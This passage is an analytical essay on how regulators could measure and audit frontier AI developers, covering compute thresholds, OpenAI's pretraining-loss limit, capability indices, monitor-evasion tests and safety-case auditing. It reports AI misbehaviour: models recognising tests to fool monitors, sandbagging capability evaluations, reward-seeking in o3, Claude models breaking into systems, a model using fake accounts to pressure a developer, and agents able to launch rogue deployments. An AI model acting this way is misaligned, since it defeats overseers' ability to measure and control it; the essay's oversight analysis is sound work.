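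Developer B's total of 6×10^25 FLOP is above the European line but below the American one, because it leaves out the compute used to train B's teacher model. If the teacher took 1.5×10^26 FLOP, including it would bring B to 2.1×10^26, slightly more than A. That seems fairer, but B may not know the teacher's total. The same rule would also put a small company over the American line if it fine-tuned a weak model on a few thousand of the teacher's answers.

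RL compute is also hard to count. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes six. Suppose B discards most of its attempts and generates ten tokens for every one it trains on. B then uses 26 operations per weight for each token it trains on, and only six of those are training in the narrow sense. If the rule let B leave out generation, B could report its 3×10^25 FLOP of RL as about 7×10^24.

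Even a full count of training compute doesn't settle how much weight to give a FLOP of RL. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that in pretraining, one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 16 bits of information. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, and the model may have written thousands of tokens to get it. By that measure RL compute should count for very little, yet RL has produced some of the largest recent gains in capability.

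B will eventually cross the American threshold anyway, because the state laws count later RL. If B makes an update every three weeks and each one uses 10^24 FLOP, its running total will reach 10^26 after 40 updates, or a little over two years. The update that takes it over the threshold could be a minor repair.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

A limit on loss would apply to how well pretraining worked instead of how much compute it used. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is the better measure to track, because new and surprising capabilities come mainly from progress at predicting text.

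OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. A model with loss L typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−L), which is about 37% at a loss of 0.99 and 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

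Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would then set the next limit. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want other companies included. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, says the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

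Loss has one clear advantage over compute. If Developer A finds a better pretraining algorithm, its loss falls even if it uses no more compute. For this reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus considers loss a much better measure than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki concedes. Different companies' pretraining losses are hard to compare. A loss figure doesn't correspond to any test that a safety team could act on. It also leaves out progress made after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, since some of any text is unpredictable.

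The limit could become urgent quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, and Mowshowitz notes that the company admits its held-out text set is small. Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. That would help separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods, which matters to a regulator choosing between a limit on loss and a limit on compute.

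### Why loss per token can't be compared

OpenAI's figures are averages per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a test passage is 4,000 bytes long (a byte is roughly one character of English). Developer A's tokenizer, the program that divides up the text, splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, and Developer B's splits it into 1,250. Both models predict the whole passage equally well, so each model's token losses add up to 900.

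| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Total loss on the passage** | 900 | 900 |
| **Tokens** | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| **Loss per token** | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| **Loss per byte** | 0.225 | 0.225 |

A limit of 0.76 per token would stop B and let A continue, even though both models predict the text equally well. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, because the passage has 4,000 bytes whichever tokenizer a developer uses.

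This problem would affect the two companies in the debate. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit on loss per token. Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers isn't hard. They are right that the adjustment isn't hard, but OpenAI's own graph may need it too. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for the tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer cut code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would be about 0.86 in the old tokenizer's units, and its improvement on GPT-4 would be much larger than it appears.

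Loss per byte is comparable only if every developer measures it on the same text. A company's own code is probably easier for its model to predict, since the model has seen similar code in training. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared dataset. The dataset would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it.

### How to raise a loss on purpose

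A developer facing a limit would want its loss to look high. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its average loss would be infinite, because it assigns a probability of zero to any token containing that letter and −log 0 is infinite.

Anyone would notice an infinite loss, but a developer could raise the loss slightly instead. Suppose one token in 500 contains a rare symbol, and the developer trains the model to give those tokens a probability of e^(−50). This adds about 50 ÷ 500, or 0.1, to the average loss. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then score 0.80, and most users would never notice the flaw.

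Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps to retrain the model briefly to recover abilities the developer has hidden. Even honest developers would present difficult cases. For example, a model trained to predict several tokens at once might do worse on a test of predicting the next one. OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet say who would judge such cases. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's reply mentions evaluators working inside the companies.

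### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, measured on the company's own code. Kaplan says only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Even comparing slopes takes some care, because in the example above a 10% improvement would lower A's loss per token by 0.09 and B's by 0.072.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out RL. The table combines OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index.

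| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. This makes sense if SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, is right that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model. The 22 points would then come almost entirely from later training and longer reasoning. GPT-4.5 has a better base model but scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

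If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.89 in 2024, GPT-4.5 would have broken it but o3, the more capable model, would not have. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

A limit on loss can miss large gains from RL and longer reasoning, which added 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o while its loss fell by 0.028. By a rough conversion at that rate, a 22-point gain would need loss to fall by about 0.06, which would take nearly three years at OpenAI's pace before 2026.

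Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the same effect for 19 open-weight reasoning models, using losses that don't depend on the tokenizer. Among models whose base models were equally good, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public index that combines many benchmarks. The best open-weight models overall rose by 13.3 points a year. If frontier developers behaved the same way, a loss limit could cut the speed of progress by roughly half at most. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to them, especially since developers facing a limit would put more effort into everything the limit didn't cover.

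Kaplan warns that this shift towards RL "may be a more dangerous path". The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in later versions of o3 supports the warning. But better pretraining has dangers too, because models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, and Pachocki expects current ways of auditing models to work less well as loss falls. Nobody has measured which danger grows faster for the same gain in capability. Regulators who limit only pretraining would therefore be assuming, with little evidence, that RL is safer.

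Larsen and colleagues would still accept the limit as one part of a larger agreement. They think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they expect extending a standard to be easier than creating the first one. That is a reasonable argument for starting with a limit on loss, provided the agreement sets a date for adding a measure that covers RL.

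### A capability index

Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete measure. Kaplan named three in reply: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is the best-known public measure of overall capability. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It relies on item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers also use. For a related index of mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

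1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Models can then share a scale even if they didn't all take the same tests.

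Unlike loss, such an index covers gains from any stage of training, but the choice of benchmarks can still favour one pipeline. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as others. Those three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers and developers can easily use RL. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a machine-learning test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. An index made mostly of checkable tasks might therefore overstate how capable Developer B's model is at other tasks.

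The scores in Kaplan's table also can't be compared with Epoch's public ones. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page, Anthropic adapted the index using hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with little overlap to connect the two scales. A common limit would require one organisation to run a single version of the index.

A developer facing a limit would also want a low score, and could train its model to fail certain kinds of question. Outside testers might recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model. Another drawback is that testers can't get a useful score from a base model until it has had some post-training. Loss can be measured earlier, and Kaplan notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

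### Tests of evading monitors

A limit could instead apply to how often a model goes undetected when it does something its overseers would want to stop. For METR's February 2026 progress report, researchers gave agents a second task to pursue alongside an ordinary one, then had a monitor model review their actions and flag the agents doing both. Detection depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor.

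Every developer would therefore have to use the same monitor. If developer A used its newest model as the monitor and developer B used an older, weaker one, B's agent would look more evasive for reasons unrelated to its training. But if the regulator kept the same monitor for years, it would eventually be measuring evasion of a monitor that nobody used any more.

This measure is closest to the milestone in Pachocki's proposal, and it rewards developers for keeping their models easy to oversee. It is also the most vulnerable to evaluation awareness, because a model that recognised the test could let the monitor catch it and then behave differently in real use. Developers could run the test on versions of the model saved during RL, though probably not on a base model that can't yet carry out long tasks.

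### AI's share of AI research

Kaplan's third measure addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a way to estimate how much of the company's research AI does and gives current figures.

The same share can mean quite different things at different companies. Suppose AI does 80% of the staff's work at both A and B, ten times as fast as people would. That work then takes 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10, or 28%, of the time it used to take. But A spent half of each project waiting for pretraining runs to finish, and B spent only a tenth waiting, since its RL runs are short. If the waiting time stays the same, the gains are

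A: 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28) ≈ 1.6 times as fast

B: 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.28) ≈ 2.8 times as fast

A limit on AI's share of the work would treat the two companies alike, although AI is speeding up B far more. A limit on the speed-up itself would make more sense, but the speed-up is very hard to measure. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

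A developer could also make its share look lower by having an engineer approve each of an AI's decisions with a click. But the measure is always available, even before a dangerous model exists. It is also unlikely to push developers towards a riskier training method, since the easiest way to comply is to have people do more of the work.

### Counting all of a company's compute

A regulator could also measure how much compute a whole company uses and how the company divides it among training, experiments and customers. Anthropic reports its compute allocation. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on compute to limits on what a model can do.

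A company-wide count avoids several problems with counting compute model by model. It includes the compute used for generation in reinforcement learning as well as for training. It counts a teacher model's compute once, in the accounts of the company that trained it. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could check the total against chips and electricity bills. The weak point is the boundary between research and serving customers, because a company can learn from work it does for customers and might record an experiment as a sale.

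Equal caps would still affect developers differently. If each developer could use 10^27 FLOP a year for research and training, A could repeat its training five times and B 16 times. Better algorithms would also let both do more with the same allowance each year.

Under either kind of cap, companies can also build up unused capacity for later progress. Larsen and colleagues point out that under a loss limit, companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If someone stole those algorithms, or the limit ended, progress could jump. A compute cap would leave companies with spare chips that they could quickly move back to research.

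### Choosing a measure for each job

| Measure | Comparable across pipelines | Hard to game | Available before training ends | Push towards riskier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute of one model** | Poor | Fair, with access to records | Yes, before it starts | Some, towards unexamined teachers |
| **Pretraining loss** | Fair for base models, per byte on shared text; leaves out RL | Poor without auditors | Yes | Strong, towards RL |
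| **Capability index** | Fair, if the benchmarks are broad | Poor without fine-tuning by testers | Partly | Little |
| **Evading monitors** | Fair, with one shared monitor | Poor if models recognise the test | Partly | Little, unless developers train against the monitor |
| **AI's share of AI research** | Poor | Poor | Yes | Little |
| **Company-wide compute** | Fair | Fair | Yes | Little |

No measure does well on all four questions, so it is encouraging that both companies are willing to use more than one. Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements", and Kaplan offers to share data with OpenAI and others.

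How a rule combines measures matters as much as which measures it uses. Suppose the first limit is a loss of 0.20 per byte and a capability score of 160. Developer A, with a loss of 0.19 and a score of 158, has crossed only the loss line. Developer B, with a loss of 0.22 and a score of 162, has crossed only the score line. If a developer must stop only when it crosses both lines, neither has to stop. If crossing either line is enough, both must stop, which is the more consistent result for two models of similar ability.

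The "either" version will also catch some harmless models, such as a good base model that its developer never trains further. If the rule only triggers testing, the developer of a harmless model spends a few weeks on tests. But a rule that halts training could delay that developer by months, so the developer should be able to show through deeper tests that its model isn't dangerous.

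## Can outside auditors judge arguments that differ between developers?

A developer that wants to show its model isn't dangerous needs someone outside the company to judge the evidence. Safety cases and developer-written plans also need outside judgment, because a regulator that lets each company make its own argument has to be able to recognise a bad one. Frontier AI has little more than a year of experience with such reviews, compared with decades in other industries, and much of that year's experience comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic.

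### Three questions an auditor could answer

People use "audit" to mean checking whether a company followed its plan, whether the plan is good enough, or whether the model is safe. A company can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, it might follow a weak plan perfectly, or ignore half of a strong plan and still have a harmless model because the model isn't capable of much.

Auditors can check whether a company followed its plan mostly by looking at its records. For example, Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. An auditor with the traffic logs could have found the gap without knowing how Anthropic trains its models.

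The auditor needs to know which plan counts. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework". In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says the second document is weaker and has no binding provisions on models that only Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. An auditor who checked only the compliance framework could give Anthropic a clean report even if the company had broken a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

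To judge whether a plan is good enough, an auditor needs a standard to compare it with and enough expertise to notice what is missing. To judge whether the model is safe, the auditor also needs tests of the model and some idea of how far to trust them. Differences in training matter most for this second judgment.

| | Did the company follow its plan? | Is the plan good enough? | Is the model safe? |
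|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Yes | Only the company's internal controls | No |
| **Great American AI Act (draft)** | Yes | Yes, against "acceptable" mitigation | Only indirectly |
| **White House Accord** | Not directly | Partly: do the controls work? | No |

The law firm Cooley, which advises companies on preparing for audits, expects AI audits to cover judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. Illinois's law requires less, but it has auditors recommend improvements, so an auditor who found a useless safeguard could at least mention it. The federal draft is more demanding. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that licensed verifiers would assess the plan twice a year and whenever the director of CAISI asked.

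### How plans have worked in other industries

Some of the best evidence comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how to use or release less of these chemicals. In a 2007 study, the environmental economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws. The laws were associated with a fall of roughly 30% in reported releases, which is impressive for laws that mostly required planning. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the first plans had already found the cheap improvements. The factories also reported their own releases, so some of the fall may reflect changes in reporting.

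Hazard-analysis plans in the food industry have a mixed record. Before American poultry plants had to write them, about 20% of the chickens that officials tested carried Salmonella. The rate fell to about 9% by 2000 but was back up to 16% by 2005, although the plants still had their plans. The rate fell again after the Department of Agriculture began concentrating on the plants with the worst results. Regulators introduced the plans together with a Salmonella limit, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but the rebound suggests that plans work better when someone keeps measuring the result. A later study estimated that similar rules for fruit juice prevented roughly 500 illnesses a year.

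Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. An operator can't run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive has accepted its safety case. No accident on that scale has happened in British waters since, which is encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work, because such accidents were already rare and platforms have improved for other reasons. The regulator therefore also counts smaller events that could have become disasters. In the year to March 2010 it recorded 85 major or significant leaks of oil and gas, up from 61 the year before, so accepted safety cases hadn't put an end to serious leaks.

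In all three industries, officials could compare the plans with something countable. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, but regulators could count the equivalent of gas leaks, such as agents escaping their test environments. The count would depend on how hard the company looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. Staff found a fourth only because they were gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

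### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a hot duct. In 2004 the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had delivered a safety case that was supposed to find such dangers.

In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Neither the Ministry of Defence's team nor QinetiQ, the independent adviser, noticed this, and QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly.

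Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to make a case that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could cause harm. She also found very little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. She admires the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. SUBSAFE accepts only evidence that someone else can verify, such as measurements and inspection records, and no submarine certified under it has been lost.

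Defenders of safety cases reply that confirmation bias can affect any method. An engineer can fill in a checklist or design a test while assuming the answer, and BAE's staff treated the safety case much like a checklist. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. SUBSAFE would also be hard to copy. It covers the narrow problem of keeping water out of a submarine and resurfacing if water gets in, while the ways a general-purpose model could cause harm are far less well understood.

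These replies show that safety cases needn't be worse than the alternatives, but Leveson's criticism still applies to the reviewer. QinetiQ's independence on paper achieved nothing. An AI developer whose model has served millions of people for a year without a disaster is in much the same position as the Nimrod's engineers, so the outside team should raise its doubts about a safety case before it reads the developer's reassurances.

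### Why METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, the closest thing in frontier AI to a full safety case, and METR has reviewed several of them. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought had too few respondents and too few answer options. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

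The next Risk Report covered the period up to July 2026 and raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR assessed it that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

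Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, which any developer could claim in much the same way. Part of another is that Anthropic's particular training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that has little to do with how Anthropic trains them. As models become more capable, auditors will have to rely more on the claims about training and safeguards, which METR found least convincing.

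In a third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

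METR's written reasons were far more useful than its verdicts. If METR had only been able to say pass or fail, Anthropic would presumably have passed all three reviews, and the public would have learned almost nothing. The reviews are fairly good evidence that outsiders can find specific flaws in a developer's argument, but they don't show that two auditors would find the same ones.

Expert assessors can disagree. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. An auditor's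 verdict on those models could depend on which explanation they found more likely.

### Assessors inside the companies

METR wrote its October review from the Risk Report alone, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic didn't veto it or redact anything, but an auditor who needs the company's permission to publish isn't fully independent. The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can no longer block their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

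OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Redactions make it especially hard to compare developers. Anthropic gives training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, so outsiders are least likely to see the parts of an argument that depend on the training pipeline. Someone who reads public reports on Developers A and B could compare their test scores, but would have to trust the auditors about almost everything else.

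*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published under a pseudonym, may be the harshest criticism of these arrangements. It argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside.

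METR's reviews are more critical than one would expect from a captured auditor, and Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced that it couldn't veto the reviews. But the point about authority still holds, because Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily and could presumably end it. Anthropic compares the METR team to bank examiners, who don't depend on the bank's goodwill.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

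The Accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour, and an auditor might assess controls it had helped design. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to another audit firm, A-LIGN, also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors.

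Both firms would benefit from such rules. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, and accreditation is among Desai's recommendations. Strict qualifications can also keep out small research groups that understand models better than an accounting firm does. But an experiment with no connection to either firm provides good evidence for the basic concern.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan checked the auditors' work in a study published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in their smoke, but 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.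 Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

Gujarat's auditors were measuring a number and still got it wrong, apparently because honest auditors lost customers. An auditor who has to judge a developer's reasoning has much more room to be lenient. Illinois's conflict-of-interest rules should help, but developers there still choose their auditors. The federal draft would license auditors without changing who hires them. Assigning auditors at random would be hard with only a handful of qualified organisations, but a regulator could still collect the fees centrally and have a second team repeat part of each audit.

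### Levels of assurance

Auditors in other fields already state how thoroughly they checked. An accountant who gives "reasonable assurance" has gathered enough evidence to say that the accounts are fairly presented. One who gives "limited assurance" has done less work and says only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of AI auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest is a short audit of particular systems, in which the auditor has limited access. At higher levels, the auditor sees more private information and relies less on what the company says. The highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier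 developers generally and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top two levels need research that nobody has done yet. METR's October review would probably sit near the bottom of this scale, and its embedded team's work somewhat higher.

Levels like these make it harder for a company to present a brief review as a thorough one, and they mostly don't depend on the training method. But a level describes how thorough the audit was, not how safe the model is, so a dangerous model could receive an excellent level 3 audit. Computer security has a similar problem with the Common Criteria, an international scheme that grades evaluations of products from 1 to 7. A higher grade mainly means that the evaluators examined the product more rigorously, but for years customers have often assumed it means the product is more secure.

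Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Developers don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. When Anthropic calls a risk "low", for instance, another developer could use the same word for a risk ten times as high. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is therefore premature. Assurance levels can't make up for vague claims, because an auditor needs a clear claim to check.

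### Comparable verdicts for Developers A and B

In their safety cases, Developers A and B both claimed that at most 2 in every 1,000 determined attacks would succeed. Suppose three audit teams examine both cases. They all use the same evidence but differ in how much they allow for hidden abilities and linked safeguards. Their estimates of successful attacks per 1,000 are:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
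|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer A** | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| **Developer B** | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

Every audit team thinks developer A's model is safer than developer B's. But if A hires team 3 and B hires team 1, A fails and B passes. The differences between the teams are much larger than the difference between the developers, so B would pass mostly because of the team it chose.

The simplest solution is to have one team examine both developers. METR tried something like this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. This conclusion is about the companies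 as a group, which is easier to reach than a ranking, but the exercise shows that one process can cover developers with different pipelines.

Relying on one team has its own risk, because any mistake in its method would affect every company. METR is already the only organisation on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's published lists of assessors. A regulator could instead allow several teams and regularly have them all grade the same case. If team 3's estimates were always about three times team 1's, the regulator would find out before anyone's licence depended on the difference. In the EconoTimes article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

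Comparable verdicts would also require a shared claim, as in the safety-case template. The evidence could differ, as long as the auditor graded each piece on the same scale:

1. The developer has stated it.
2. The auditor has checked it against the developer's records.
3. The auditor has repeated the test and got a similar result.
4. The auditor has designed a separate test to prove the claim wrong, and failed.

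These grades apply to individual pieces of evidence, whereas AVERI's levels apply to a whole audit. They would show readers that a case with ten grade 4 results still depended on one unsupported statement. For A and B, a one-page summary might look like this:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | At most 2 successes in 1,000 attacks, for six months | The same |
| **Auditor's best estimate** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
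| **Range after allowing for open doubts** | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| **Weakest evidence the claim needs** | Grade 2: whether refusals hold up outside tests | Grade 1: how the teacher model was trained |
| **Did redactions hide anything important?** | No | Yes, details of the RL graders |
| **Verdict** | Shown | Not shown |

"Not shown" is a better verdict here than "unsafe", because B's model may well be as safe as A's. B could narrow the range by getting the teacher's developer to open its records, or lower it by improving its own filter. If the filter let through half as many attacks, the range would fall to between 0.5 and 1.35, and B would meet the claim without the auditor learning anything more about how the teacher was trained.
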